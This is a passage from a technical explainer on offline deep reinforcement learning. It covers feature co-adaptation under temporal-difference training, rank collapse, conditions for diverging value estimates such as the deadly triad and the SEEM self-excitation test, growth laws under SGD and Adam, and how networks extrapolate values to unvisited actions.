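The evidence that feature norms grow is therefore stronger than the evidence that TD training keeps making feature directions more alike. The value estimates could stay level while the norms grow if the output weights w shrank, or if φ grew in directions nearly perpendicular to w.

### How noise selects among networks that fit equally well

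The TD loss does not explicitly reward large dot products. Kumar and colleagues attribute them to *implicit regularisation*, a tendency of the training procedure to reach some solutions rather than others with the same loss. Their theory extends earlier results on supervised learning with noisy labels.

A network with far more weights than data points can fit the data exactly in many ways. Exact gradient descent stops at the first such solution it reaches, because the gradient there is zero. Noisy gradient descent keeps moving, and the noise doesn't cancel out completely.

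The smallest example has two weights, u and v, an output f = uv and a single label, 1. Any pair with uv = 1 fits perfectly, including (1, 1), (2, 0.5) and (10, 0.1). Suppose that fresh random noise disturbs the label at every step, and let e be the output minus the noisy label. A gradient step of size α changes the weights to u − αev and v − αeu. Squaring both and subtracting gives

$$u_{\text{new}}^2-v_{\text{new}}^2=(1-\alpha^2e^2)\,(u^2-v^2)$$

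The terms proportional to α cancel, and the gap between u² and v² shrinks a little at every step where e isn't zero. Without noise, e goes to zero and the gap stops shrinking, but noise keeps e from settling at zero, so the weights move along the curve uv = 1 until u and v are nearly equal in size. The gradient of f with respect to its weights is (v, u), and its squared length is u² + v², which is 100.01 at (10, 0.1), 4.25 at (2, 0.5) and 2 at (1, 1). The noise therefore brings the gradient's length close to its minimum on that curve.

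For a general network f with label noise, the corresponding quantity is

$$R(\theta)=\sum_i\|\nabla_\theta f_\theta(x_i)\|^2$$

Here noisy gradient descent can settle only at weights where no small change that preserves the fit would lower R to first order. A small gradient means that small changes in the weights barely affect the predictions, which is usually a good sign for generalisation. The drift is slow because the shrinking in the example proceeds at a rate proportional to α², while fitting proceeds at a rate proportional to α. Such an effect should therefore show mainly in long training runs, and offline methods often make millions of updates on the same data.

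### The extra term in TD training

To adapt the argument to TD training, write x for the recorded pair (s, a) and x′ for the pair (s′, a′) in its target. The update direction, summed over the data, is

$$g(\theta)=\sum_i\nabla Q(x_i)\,\big[Q(x_i)-r_i-\gamma Q(x_i')\big]$$

At a solution where every TD error is zero, the bracket is zero, so a small change in the weights affects g only through the bracket's derivative. That derivative is ∇Q(x) in supervised regression but ∇Q(x) − γ∇Q(x′) in TD training, because the TD target also changes with the weights, even though the update rule treats it as a constant.

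This difference carries through to the regulariser. Theorem 3.1 in the *DR3* paper gives a general formula that depends on the shape of the noise. If the accumulated noise is equally large in all directions, the formula becomes

$$R_{\text{TD}}(\theta)=\sum_i\Big(\|\nabla Q(x_i)\|^2-\gamma\,\nabla Q(x_i)\cdot\nabla Q(x_i')\Big)$$

with ∇Q(x′) held constant when differentiating. The squared gradient norm is the same as in supervised learning. The second term is new, and its minus sign means that a larger dot product between the gradients makes R_TD smaller. That dot product is the tangent kernel between consecutive pairs, so for the output weights alone the new term reduces to −γφ(x)·φ(x′), which contains exactly the quantity that rose in the experiments.

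The theorem gives the conditions under which a zero-error solution is stable under noisy TD updates. Disturbances that change the TD errors must die out. Along the remaining directions, where the errors stay at zero, the solution must be a stationary point of R_TD. The theorem assumes a small step size, many more weights than data points, and noise confined to the same directions as the gradients at the recorded pairs. Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows the shape of the noise in practice, so the simple formula is a modelling choice.

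This mechanism works only if the network's features can change. If the features are fixed and only w learns, the gradients of the value estimate don't depend on the weights, so R_TD is constant and noise doesn't push training toward one solution over another.

### Why recorded next actions restrain the features

In offline SARSA with whole trajectories, every x′ also occurs as the starting pair x of another transition, except at the end of an episode. Its squared gradient norm is then part of the sum too. For any two vectors p and q, p·q is at most half of ‖p‖² + ‖q‖². Applying this to each consecutive pair and adding up gives

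$$R_{\text{TD}}(\theta)\;\ge\;(1-\gamma)\sum_i\|\nabla Q(x_i)\|^2$$

Since γ is below 1, the right-hand side is positive and grows with the gradients. Long gradients raise the penalty through the norm term more than they lower it through the dot products, so SARSA should behave much like supervised regression, as it did on Atari.

The recorded walk in the corridor has three starting pairs, (A, right), (B, right) and (C, right), and the last ends the episode. If all three have the feature vector (L, 0) and γ = 0.9, the output-weight part of R_TD is 3L² − 0.9 × 2L² = 1.2L², which increases with L.

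Now suppose the target for (B, right) uses the missing pair (C, down), with features (L, 0), while the recorded pairs keep the features (1, 0). Then R_TD = 3 − 0.9 × (1 + L) = 2.1 − 0.9L, which falls from 1.2 at L = 1 to −87.9 at L = 100. No recorded transition starts at (C, down), so its feature vector appears only in a dot product, and no norm term penalises its length.

This protection also depends on the data. If a dataset contains scattered transitions instead of whole trajectories, many of the next state-action pairs it records never occur as starting pairs, so the bound fails for SARSA too.

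The theory gives a good reason why nothing stops φ(x′) from growing, but a weaker one for why it should grow in the first place. R_TD treats the gradient at x′ as a constant, so its derivative moves φ(x) towards a fraction of φ(x′) but has no direct effect on φ(x′). If x′ is a recorded pair, its own norm term shortens φ(x′); otherwise, φ(x′) changes only because x′ shares weights with the recorded pairs.

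The last-layer simplification also fits some networks better than others. *Understanding and Stabilizing Deep Q-Learning via Controlled Bootstrapping and Regulated Value Dynamics* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes the common design for discrete actions such as joystick moves, in which one encoder computes features from the state and each action has its own output weights. Here φ′ depends on s′ but not on a′, so φ·φ′ is the same whether a′ was recorded or is missing from the data. Any difference must come from the gradients of the earlier layers, which pass through the chosen action's output weights.

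### A good network that got worse

If the theory is right, TD training should move a network away from small dot products, even if its policy is excellent. Kumar and colleagues tested this by starting DQN and CQL from a saved network that played well and had relatively small dot products. With further training on the fixed dataset, the scores immediately began to fall and the dot products began to rise. On the game Asterix, the CQL agent's score fell from 5,000 to about 2,000 within 100 iterations.

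The training loss was generally small in these runs, so the networks could still fit their targets. Inflated values for unfamiliar actions are also an unlikely explanation for the decline with CQL, because CQL suppresses them. The test shows that dot products and scores changed together, but not whether one caused the other. Two further results support a causal link. The scores fell less when the researchers penalised the dot products directly, and they also proved that TD training on fixed features can't converge if the dot products are large enough relative to the feature norms.

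### The earlier finding of rank collapse

A year earlier, largely the same team had reported a different change in the features. In *Implicit Under-Parameterization Inhibits Data-Efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues (2020) measured how many directions a network's features use. They stacked the feature vectors of a batch into a matrix and computed its singular values, which measure the size of the batch along perpendicular directions. The *effective rank* is the smallest number of singular values that account for 99% of their sum. On Atari, networks with 512 features ended with an effective rank of only 20 to 100.

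The collapse happened even with four times as much data. In a gridworld, it also happened when the researchers restarted the network from random weights before each round of fitting, so damage accumulated in the weights over earlier rounds wasn't the cause. Regression onto the true optimal values kept the rank much higher. As the rank fell, the features became less able to represent the optimal values, and the error of the best linear fit from the features to those values rose steadily.

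The proposed mechanism, like the later one, relies on training that repeatedly fits a network to its own output. When values are close to converging, the targets nearly equal the previous estimates. Gradient descent strengthens large singular values faster than small ones, and each round starts from features that the previous round has already concentrated in fewer directions. Kumar and colleagues proved versions of this for kernel regression and for deep networks without activation functions, but not for ReLU networks.

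Rank and co-adaptation measure different things. Multiplying every feature vector by 10 multiplies the dot products by 100 but doesn't change the effective rank. Now suppose there are 256 transitions, and the two state-action pairs in each have identical features, perpendicular to those of all other transitions. The effective rank is 254, close to the maximum of 256, even though the features within each transition have a cosine of 1. Something similar happened in the *DR3* experiments, where the rank of REM, a method that trains many value estimates on shared features, stayed high while its dot products grew large.

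The two studies also seem to disagree about bootstrapping. In the 2020 experiments, rank collapsed when a network evaluated a fixed policy by bootstrapping but not when it fitted recorded returns, so the 2020 paper placed bootstrapping at the core of the problem. The SARSA result shows why this comparison isn't decisive. Evaluating a policy by bootstrapping normally uses next actions drawn from the policy, some of which are missing from the data, so the comparison may have changed both whether the network bootstrapped and whether its targets relied on unseen actions.

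A large follow-up weakened the case for rank as a warning sign. In *An Empirical Study of Implicit Regularization in Deep Offline RL*, Gulcehre, Srinivasan and colleagues (2022) trained offline networks on Atari and two other sets of tasks, with a wide range of learning rates, activation functions, dataset sizes and extra losses. Higher rank went with better scores for one algorithm and a narrow range of settings, but across the broad range the relationship disappeared and almost reversed. Some changes, such as a different activation function, raised the rank without improving performance. Gulcehre and colleagues also concluded that bootstrapping alone doesn't explain the collapse in rank. The link between rank and performance remained strong for DQN with ReLU units and many updates on a fixed dataset, which is close to the setting where co-adaptation appeared.

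### Does training ever reach zero error?

The derivation of R_TD starts from a network whose TD errors are all zero. Yue and colleagues object that this usually doesn't hold in practical reinforcement learning, and that the theory depends on label noise from stochastic gradient descent. If the errors stay far from zero, ordinary TD updates keep changing the network and can outweigh a drift proportional to the square of the step size.

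The objection applies to the explanation, not to the measurements. The dot products rose, and SARSA differed from TD with sampled actions, whether or not R_TD is the reason. The run that started from a good checkpoint comes closest to meeting the theory's assumption, since its losses were small, though not zero.

Yue and colleagues propose a different cause of large kernels, which applies at any level of error. A ReLU network without normalisation is linear far from its data, so its features and gradients grow longer as the input does. An action at the edge of the permitted range can therefore have a large dot product with every recorded action, just as the input (6, 8) in the toy network had a larger dot product with (3, 4) than (3, 4) had with itself. If the policy then selects such actions, the targets contain long feature vectors even without noise.

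This account fits robot control, where actions are numbers that can be large or small. It is less convincing for Atari, where actions are discrete and pixel values have a fixed range. Implicit regularisation is still the more specific explanation for Atari, although its assumptions hold at best approximately.

### A measurement that points the other way

Before either of these theories, Bengio, Pineau and Precup (2020) found in *Interference and Generalization in Temporal Difference Learning* that bootstrapping makes gradients at neighbouring states less alike. They trained networks on games recorded from an expert Atari agent, using TD(λ), which mixes targets with different amounts of bootstrapping. At λ = 0 the target uses the estimate for the next state, and as λ approaches 1 it approaches the full recorded return. On Ms. Pac-Man, the cosine between gradients at nearby states increased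 as λ approached 1.

The conflict is partly due to measurement, because cosine similarity doesn't depend on length, which accounts for much of the growth in the *DR3* experiments. The TD(λ) networks also estimated the values of recorded states, so their targets didn't involve any missing actions, and they trained for only 500,000 steps. In that case, R_TD predicts no runaway growth, but it also predicts that training should resemble regression. Bengio and colleagues found clearly less similar gradients than in regression, which the theory doesn't explain.

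They also trained networks with Q-learning, which does use missing actions, and measured how much an update at one state reduced the TD loss at its neighbours. The reduction was less than a tenth of that with regression. They took this as a sign that updates hardly generalise, but strong co-adaptation could produce the same result, because an update can then change the values a lot while barely changing the loss. If an update raises the values of a neighbouring state-action pair and its successor by 1 each, the neighbour's target rises by γ. With γ = 0.99, its TD error changes by only 0.01.

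### TD training can also produce useful features

In *On the Feature Evolution of Temporal Difference Learning*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) prove that TD updates can teach a two-layer ReLU network features that predict value, so bootstrapping in ReLU networks doesn't inevitably cause co-adaptation. In the family of tasks they construct, the true targets are quadratic functions of a d-dimensional observation, and the network starts with random features drawn independently of those functions. Averaged over the data distribution, a single update of all the weights moves the output towards the quadratic signal 2(d + 1) times as strongly as an update of the output weights alone, or 22 times as strongly when d = 10.

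The proof also covers targets that are still inaccurate. A partly trained estimate for one stage of the task already gives the stage before it a useful signal, even if that earlier stage has no reward, so learning can spread backwards before the later estimates have converged.

The setting leaves out most of what drives co-adaptation. Observations lie on a sphere, so they all have the same length. Each task has a fixed number of stages, and each stage has its own network, so an update can't change its own target through shared weights. The agent collects a new batch of episodes with uniformly random actions before every update, whereas an offline learner reuses one dataset that may lack some actions. The random initial weights are also paired so that every initial estimate is exactly zero. The result is good evidence that early TD updates can build useful features, but we can infer little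 from it about a shared network after millions of updates on old data.

### Similar features without bootstrapping

Consecutive states often look alike, and a network tends to give similar inputs similar features however it is trained. *Rethinking Critic Learning in PPO* (Li, Yan and colleagues, 2026) found highly aligned features and gradients in value networks for language models. PPO, or proximal policy optimisation, is a common method for training language models with rewards. Its value network, the *critic*, estimates the probability of success from each partial answer. When the researchers compared these estimates with the success rates of many sampled continuations, they found that the true chance of success often changed sharply between neighbouring points in an answer while the critic's estimate barely moved. They call this failure *value flattening*.

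At first sight the critic's targets look bootstrapped, because the formula for them contains the critic's own earlier estimates V. In these experiments, however, the only reward R came at the end of an answer, and both γ and the mixing parameter λ were 1. The target at position t is then

$$V(s_t)+\sum_{k=t}^{T}\big[r_k+V(s_{k+1})-V(s_k)\big]=R$$

where V counts as zero after the last position T. Every intermediate estimate appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so they all cancel. The critic was doing supervised regression on the final outcome, and the extra TD term can't explain its aligned features.

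Li and colleagues attribute the similarity to the inputs instead. Neighbouring states in an answer differ by one token, roughly a word or part of a word, and share everything before it. The gradient for the critic's output weights is the feature vector times twice the prediction error, so similar features with errors of the same sign produce nearly parallel updates. The cosine between gradients fell as the distance between positions grew, as expected under this explanation. The loss also pushes the estimates within an answer towards the same value. Since every position in an answer has the same target, the average squared error equals the squared error of the mean estimate plus the variance of the estimates within the answer, and training reduces both.

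When the researchers applied the loss at only three well-separated positions per answer, the median effective rank of the features within an answer rose from 4.33 to 5.63, and the estimates followed the true changes more closely.

Consecutive Atari frames also overlap heavily, so a high cosine between their features is weak evidence of an effect specific to TD training. The regression and SARSA runs in the *DR3* experiments provide the necessary control because they used the same games and overlapping frames. In those runs, the dot products between consecutive features stayed low.

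## When does feature growth turn into diverging values?

Suppose a dataset contains one transition, with reward 0, and a value network has one learnable weight w. The feature equals 1 at the recorded pair x and 2 at the next pair x′, so the value estimates are w and 2w. Both true values are 0, so w = 0 fits them exactly.

If w starts at 1, with γ = 0.9 and a step size of 0.1, the target for x is 0.9 × 2 = 1.8, the estimate is 1, and the TD error is 0.8. The update adds 0.1 × 0.8 × 1 to w, which becomes 1.08. The estimate rises by 0.08, but the target rises by 0.144, to 1.944. The new error is 0.864, which is 1.08 times the old one. Every later update multiplies the error by 1.08, and after 100 updates w is about 2,200. If w starts at −1, the same rule drives it towards minus infinity.

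With feature vectors in place of single numbers, one update changes the error to

$$\delta_{\text{new}}=\big[1+\alpha\,(\gamma\,\phi\cdot\phi'-\|\phi\|^2)\big]\,\delta$$

Each update moves the target in proportion to γφ·φ′ and the estimate in proportion to ‖φ‖², so the error keeps growing when γφ·φ′ is greater than ‖φ‖².

If c is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors, the condition becomes γc‖φ′‖ > ‖φ‖. Since γ is below 1 and c is at most 1, the next pair's feature vector must be longer than the recorded pair's, and two vectors of equal length never satisfy the condition, however long or similar they are. With γ = 0.99 and identical directions, just over 1% longer is enough.

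### From one transition to a dataset

In a larger dataset, an update for one transition also changes the errors of the others. Proposition 3.2 of the *DR3* paper gives a condition for the whole dataset. If only the output weights learn and the features stay fixed, TD training fails to converge whenever

$$\sum\phi\cdot\phi'\;\ge\;\frac{1}{\gamma}\sum\|\phi\|^2$$

where both sums run over the transitions. The proof uses a result from Ghosh and Bellemare (2020), in *Representations for Stable Off-Policy Reinforcement Learning*. Each TD step multiplies the distance between the weights and the TD solution by I − αM, where M = Σφ(φ − γφ′)ᵀ. For small steps, this distance shrinks to zero from every starting point exactly when all eigenvalues of M have positive real parts. An eigenvalue is the factor by which a matrix stretches a direction that it doesn't turn.

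The eigenvalues of a matrix add up to its trace, the sum of its diagonal entries. The trace of M is Σ‖φ‖² − γΣφ·φ′. If the inequality in the proposition holds, the trace is zero or negative, so at least one eigenvalue has a zero or negative real part.

The condition is sufficient but not necessary for non-convergence. If we add a second transition to the one-weight example, one that ends the episode and has its own weight and a feature of 3, the dot products sum to 2. This is far below (1 + 9)/0.9 ≈ 11.1, so the condition is not met. But the first weight still grows by 8% per update, because the second transition doesn't affect it.

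The trace of M is also the output-weight part of R_TD, the quantity that noisy TD training tends to lower according to the theory in the previous section, so the proposition's condition is the same as R_TD ≤ 0. In the corridor, when the target for (B, right) used the missing pair (C, down) with features (L, 0), this quantity was 2.1 − 0.9L. Training the output weights on those features diverges once L exceeds about 2.33. The threshold would be about 1.11 if (B, right) were the only transition, but the other two transitions counteract the growth of the shared weight.

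### The deadly triad

Researchers knew about this kind of divergence long before deep value networks. Baird's *Residual Algorithms* (1995) gives an early example in which a linear value function diverges when training updates all states equally often. The features 1 and 2 come from an example in Tsitsiklis and Van Roy's *Analysis of Temporal-Difference Learning* (1997), which also proves that TD training of a linear value function converges if it samples states as often as the process itself visits them. The conference version, *Analysis of Temporal-Difference Learning with Function Approximation*, adds that for any other sampling frequencies, training diverges for some process and some set of features.

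In the one-weight example, whether w grows depends on how often each state is updated. If x′ leads back to itself with reward 0, an update at x′ has the target 1.8w and the estimate 2w, so it lowers w by 4%, while an update at x raises w by 8%. If training alternates between the two, w still grows, but with three updates at x′ for every update at x, w shrinks towards zero. *Deep Reinforcement Learning and the Deadly Triad* (van Hasselt, Doron and colleagues, 2018) points out that an agent that follows the process stays at x′ and makes many such corrections. Training on an offline dataset with no transitions from x′ never makes them.

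All three ingredients of the deadly triad (function approximation, bootstrapping and data from another policy) are present here. *Learning to Play* (2026), a text on reinforcement learning and games, notes that two of the three may be enough for instability. Tsitsiklis and Van Roy had earlier constructed a nonlinear value function that diverges under ordinary TD training, although they called it somewhat contrived and left open whether the same happens with neural networks.

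Van Hasselt and colleagues note that a target network only slows the divergence in this example. After each copy to the target network, w moves towards 1.8 times the copied weight and can't pass that value until the next copy. If training fits each target completely before the next copy, w grows from 1 to 1.8, then 3.24, then 5.83.

The triad names the ingredients of divergence but doesn't tell us which combinations diverge. Achiam and colleagues took a step towards an answer by writing the change in all Q-values at once:

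$$Q_{\text{new}}\approx Q+\alpha\,K D\,(\mathcal{T}^*Q-Q)$$

K is the matrix of tangent kernels, which describes how the network generalises. D is a diagonal matrix of ρ, the frequency of each state-action pair in the data. 𝒯*Q holds the bootstrapped targets. Because the three parts multiply, a weakness in one can amplify a weakness in another.

They then derived a condition under which the update always brings the estimates closer to the correct values when K is constant. Besides a small enough step, it requires for every pair i that

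$$(1+\gamma)\sum_{j\ne i}|K_{ij}|\,\rho_j\;\le\;(1-\gamma)\,K_{ii}\,\rho_i$$

With γ = 0.99, the condition requires the frequency-weighted kernels between a pair and all other pairs to add up to at most about 0.5% of the pair's own term. A pair missing from the data has ρ = 0, so it violates the condition as soon as an update on any recorded pair affects it. Achiam and colleagues call the condition extremely restrictive. Training that violates it may still converge, so the condition can't distinguish networks that will diverge from those that won't.

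One of the failure modes they list is *overshooting*, which happens when the step is too large for the kernel. If x and x′ have the same features (L, 0) and the step size is 0.1, an update multiplies the error by 1 − 0.01L². The factor is 0.99 for L = 1 but −1.25 for L = 15, so in the second case the error changes sign and grows. Long features can therefore cause divergence even when the features at x′ aren't longer than those at x. Overshooting can also happen in supervised training, and a smaller step fixes it. A smaller step doesn't fix the growth in the one-weight example, where every positive step size gives a factor above 1.

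Achiam and colleagues also describe a feedback loop between strong generalisation and missing data. If updates slightly raise the values of state-action pairs missing from the data, bootstrapping carries the increase into the recorded pairs, and the updates to those pairs raise the missing values again. A network that generalised less would leave the missing values near their starting point, and the errors would stay bounded.

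### Self-excitation and a test for it

Yue and colleagues call this loop *self-excitation* and derive a test for it in deep networks. Let X be the list of recorded pairs, and let X* contain, for each transition, the next state and the action with the highest estimate there. Define the error vector

$$u=Q(X)-r-\gamma Q(X^*)$$

which holds the TD errors with their signs reversed. Let G(X, X) be the matrix of tangent kernels among the recorded pairs, and G(X*, X) the matrix of kernels between the next pairs and the recorded pairs. A gradient step of very small size η changes the estimates at X by −ηG(X, X)u and those at X* by −ηG(X*, X)u. If the best actions stay the same, substituting these changes into the definition of u gives

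$$u_{t+1}=(I+\eta A)\,u_t,\qquad A=\gamma\,G(X^*,X)-G(X,X)$$

In the one-weight example, A is the single number 0.9 × 2 − 1 = 0.8, which gives the factor 1.08 again.

With many transitions, an eigenvector of A is a pattern of errors that an update multiplies by 1 + ηλ, where λ is the eigenvalue. If any eigenvalue has a positive real part, its pattern grows and eventually dominates u. Yue and colleagues call the largest eigenvalue the *Self-Excite Eigenvalue Measure*, or SEEM. They prove that, under assumptions discussed below, training diverges exactly when A has an eigenvalue with a positive real part.

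SEEM is a sharper test than Proposition 3.2. If only the output weights learn, the trace of A is γΣφ·φ′ − Σ‖φ‖², so the proposition checks whether the eigenvalues of A sum to at least zero. SEEM checks the largest eigenvalue. In the example with the added transition, the eigenvalues are 0.8 and −9. Their sum is negative, but the errors still diverge because 0.8 is positive. SEEM also includes the gradients of the earlier layers, which the proposition omits.

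The matrix A also shows what each part of the deadly triad contributes:

| What changes | Effect on A | Result |
|---|---|---|
| No bootstrapping | the first term disappears | supervised regression, no self-excitation |
| A table replaces the network, and the next pairs are missing from the data | an update at X can't move Q(X*), so the first term is zero | false values persist but don't grow |
| The targets use almost the same pairs as the data | A is roughly (γ − 1)G(X, X) | no positive eigenvalue |

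Yue and colleagues obtain the last row by treating each next pair as a slight variation of the recorded one. This approximation is crude because the next state can differ a lot from the current one. The conclusion also holds without the approximation if every next pair is a recorded pair and serves as a target at most once, as in offline SARSA on whole trajectories. The inequality that limited SARSA's dot products in the previous section also rules out positive eigenvalues in this case.

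Yue and colleagues tested SEEM by training networks with several discount factors on tasks from D4RL, a standard collection of offline datasets for simulated robots. Raising the discount factor γ enlarges only the first term of A, so it should make divergence more likely. The runs with a large γ had a positive SEEM, and their value estimates eventually passed a million. The threshold for divergence is γ = 0.5 in the one-weight example, but in a network it depends on the kernel.

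During training, the value estimates stayed stable until SEEM rose to a large positive value, and then both surged together. This is good evidence that SEEM detects divergence, but it gives little advance warning. The kernel's scaling also mattered. In one run on a maze task, the estimates inflated while the plain eigenvalue stayed low, and only the normalised kernel's eigenvalue showed the increase.

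### How fast the values grow

If the features never change, A is constant and the error grows exponentially, as in the one-weight example. In a deep ReLU network, the kernel grows with the weights, so self-excitation gets stronger as it increases them.

The rate follows from how ReLU networks respond to scaling. Let L now be the number of layers with weights, so L = 2 means one hidden layer and an output layer. If the biases are small enough to ignore, multiplying all the weights by p multiplies the output by pᴸ, the gradient by pᴸ⁻¹ and the kernel by p²⁽ᴸ⁻¹⁾. To check this, Yue and colleagues saved a three-layer network with biases while its values were diverging. Multiplying its parameters by 10 multiplied the output by 999.78 and the kernel by 9,999.84, close to the predicted 1,000 and 10,000.

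For L = 2, the output and the kernel both grow like p², so the kernel is proportional to the output. Write q for the size of the error, which is proportional to the estimates once they dwarf the rewards. The growth rate of q is the kernel's strength times q itself, which gives

$$\frac{dq}{dt}=C\lambda q^2,\qquad q(t)=\frac{q_0}{1-C\lambda q_0t}$$

where q₀ is the error at t = 0 and C is a constant. The denominator reaches zero at a finite time T, so the error becomes infinite after a finite number of updates. For any L of at least 2, the general law under plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD) is

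$$q(t)\;\propto\;\frac{1}{(T-t)^{L/(2L-2)}}$$

Most practitioners use Adam instead, an optimiser that divides each gradient by a running estimate of its recent size. Even if the gradients become enormous, each weight moves by only about η per update. If every weight keeps moving in the same direction, the parameter norm of a network with P parameters grows by about η√P per update, or roughly 0.095 with η = 0.0003 and 100,000 parameters. Since the output scales with the L-th power of the weights, the value estimates grow like tᴸ, where t is the number of updates.

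| Training | Parameter norm | Value estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed features, SGD | exponential | exponential |
| Two-layer ReLU network, SGD | 1/(T − t)^(1/2) | 1/(T − t) |
| Three-layer ReLU network, SGD | 1/(T − t)^(1/4) | 1/(T − t)^(3/4) |
| L-layer ReLU network, Adam | t | tᴸ |

With Adam, the values therefore grow steadily instead of blowing up suddenly, but they still have no bound. If three-layer networks follow the law, doubling the time since divergence began eventually multiplies their estimates by eight.

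The proof for Adam establishes less than the one for SGD, because Yue and colleagues assume that the gradient has already aligned with the parameter vector instead of deriving this from the training dynamics. They then check that linear growth is consistent with Adam's update rule.

#### The predicted crash at step 605

Under SGD, value estimates on robot tasks diverge too quickly for researchers to measure the curve easily, so Yue and colleagues built a simpler task. An agent moves on a plane in steps of 0.01, with eight possible actions and no rewards, so every true value is zero. The dataset contained 100 random state-action pairs. They trained a two-layer network with 200 hidden units, using a learning rate of 0.01 and γ = 0.99.

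According to the theory, the inverse of the error should fall along a straight line and reach zero when the network crashes. The researchers fitted a line to the inverse error between steps 450 and 500:

$$\frac{1}{\|u_t\|}\approx0.87-0.00144\,t$$

The fitted line reaches zero near step 605. When training continued, the network collapsed at that point, and its parameters and outputs stopped being valid numbers. The line corresponds to an error of about 7 at step 500 and well above 100 at step 600. A separate three-layer run also followed its predicted law, in which the error raised to the power −4/3 falls linearly.

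This is strong evidence for the form of the growth law. Exponential growth would have produced a curved plot of the inverse error, with no crash where the line reaches zero. However, the number 605 came from measurements taken after divergence had started, so it wasn't calculated in advance from the dataset and the starting weights.

In tests of the Adam law on D4RL tasks with a three-layer network, the parameter norm grew linearly after a certain point in training. The value estimates grew roughly cubically, following a line with a slope of about 3 on a log-log plot.

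### What the theory assumes

The growth laws apply only after a time t₀, once the actions with the highest estimates and the *direction* of the kernel have both stopped changing. A kernel with a fixed direction can still grow, but its entries keep the same proportions to one another. This assumption is weaker than the constant-kernel assumption discussed earlier, and it doesn't require infinitely wide layers. Yue and colleagues observed both kinds of stability in all the locomotion and maze tasks they tested.

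They do not know why this critical point exists, although they suspect that training always ends up near some attracting steady state. They can better explain why the state persists. When values diverge, the highest-valued actions move to the edge of the permitted range. Those actions also have the largest total kernel with the data, so each update raises their values more than those of other actions and keeps them the highest. Once the proportions are fixed, the growth reinforces itself, but the theory doesn't predict when t₀ will occur.

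The divergence in the one-weight example depends heavily on the kernel keeping its proportions. Van Hasselt and colleagues added a second learnable number, b, to the value function, so that the estimate became w(φ + b). They started b at zero and trained on both states equally often. The values first seemed to diverge, as before, but then converged to the correct value of 0.

If training updates only x, the matrix A is a single number. With γ = 0.9, w = 1 and b = 0, that number is 0.7, so the error grows. Both w and b increase, and A turns negative once w passes 4.5. The shared b adds the same amount to the kernel at x as to the kernel between x and x′, but γ discounts only the second, so this works against self-excitation. Training stops at w = 9 and b = 8, where the TD error is exactly zero. The estimates are then 81 and 90, which means they haven't diverged, although both should be 0.

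Values may eventually stop growing even if an eigenvalue is positive early in training. Van Hasselt and colleagues tested agents that kept collecting data on 57 Atari games, and 61% of the runs with plain Q-learning produced estimates outside the possible range of −100 to 100. None of the estimates became infinite, and many that passed a million later fell back into the possible range.

Several other assumptions limit the theory of Yue and colleagues. The step size must be very small, which excludes overshooting. The network must be a fully connected ReLU network without normalisation, because layer normalisation keeps SEEM low. The training data must stay fixed, because new transitions would change the direction of the kernel.

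The theory also leaves out slowly updated target networks. In the SEEM experiments, Yue and colleagues copied the current network into the target after every update, so the exact growth laws may not apply to methods that update the target more slowly. Divergence is still a risk, though. When they trained on thinned-out locomotion datasets, values diverged even with methods that penalise unfamiliar actions or keep the policy close to the data.

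### Large features with stable values

Feature co-adaptation can occur without divergence, as it did in most of the Atari experiments of Kumar and colleagues. Proposition 3.2 allows this because its condition compares the dot products with the squared norms, which can rise together. If every feature vector becomes ten times as long, both sides of the inequality become a hundred times as large, so the condition is no closer to being met.

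The inequality also requires the features of the next pairs to have a greater mean squared length over the dataset than those of the recorded pairs. With γ = 0.99, it has to be at least 2% greater, even if all directions match perfectly. A plot of rising dot products can't show whether a network satisfies the inequality.

The theory of co-adaptation assumes stable values, because it requires disturbances to the TD errors to die out. The matrix in that condition has the same nonzero eigenvalues as −A, so A has no eigenvalue with a positive real part at any solution the theory allows.

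This suggests how feature growth could lead to diverging values. Noise first lengthens the features of next state-action pairs that are missing from the data, while the values stay stable. If those features grow long enough relative to the features of recorded pairs, an eigenvalue of A turns positive and self-excitation begins. The DQN runs on Seaquest fit this order. But the connection is an inference, because Kumar and colleagues measured dot products and Yue and colleagues measured SEEM.

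Values can also diverge without this slow growth. In the one-weight example, they diverge even though the features never change. In a ReLU network, inputs far from the data have features with large norms, which can start self-excitation without any noise-driven drift.

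## Which unvisited states and actions get too much value, and which too little?

The minimum-penalty network fitted to the corridor values overvalues every state to the right of C, where its line rises above 1, and undervalues states to the left of A. If the corridor continued to the left, a cell five steps beyond A would have a true value of 0.9⁷ ≈ 0.48, but the network returns 0.36. True values have an upper and a lower limit, so linear extrapolation eventually overvalues states if the trend rises at the edge of the data and undervalues them if it falls.

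An agent that picks the action with the highest estimated value can reject an overvalued action and prefer an undervalued one. Suppose the true value of an action a is −a² and the data cover actions from −0.5 to 0.5. Linear continuation gives −0.75 at a = 1, where the true value is −1. This estimate is too high, but the agent still rejects the action because the best value in the data is 0. If the true value is a² instead, the estimate at a = 1 is 0.75 and the true value is 1. This estimate is too low, but it is still higher than any value in the data.

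*Penalizing Infeasible Actions and Reward Scaling in Reinforcement Learning with Offline Data* (2025) aims for the harmless case, in which estimates outside the convex hull of the data level off or fall, staying below the best value inside it. A toy example in the paper shows why data alone can't guarantee this. The researchers trained a ReLU network on a cone, where the value is proportional to the distance from the centre, using only points within 0.5 of the centre. The estimates kept rising outside that disc, which the researchers describe as catastrophic overestimation. But the cone's formula also gives rising values there, so a network that followed it exactly would make no error by that formula. The estimates are too high only if the true values stop rising at the edge of the disc, and the training points don't show whether they do.

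### Updates that move distant values more than nearby ones

Training produces the edge trend, and the tangent kernel shows how. Yue and colleagues computed the kernel between the point (0.1, 0.2) and points across the input range, using a ReLU network with two inputs and one hidden layer of 10,000 units. The kernel was small around (0.1, 0.2) and large at the borders of the range, whereas people usually expect a kernel, as a measure of similarity, to fade with distance. An update that changes the prediction at (0.1, 0.2) changes the prediction at (4, 4) about 4.5 times as much.

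They also prove that for a network with one hidden layer, the kernel between an input x and a multiple λx grows in proportion to λ when λ is large. In the toy network from the first section, an update at (3, 4) moved the value at (6, 8) about twice as much as it moved the value at (3, 4). The same update changes nothing at (−3, −4), because both hidden units are off there. The amplification affects distant inputs that switch on the same units as the data.

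For those inputs, the sign of the training errors determines whether values rise or fall. A new network usually returns values near zero. If rewards are positive, the first targets are above the estimates, and each update raises the values of recorded inputs a little and those of distant inputs more. With negative rewards, values fall faster at distant inputs than at recorded ones.

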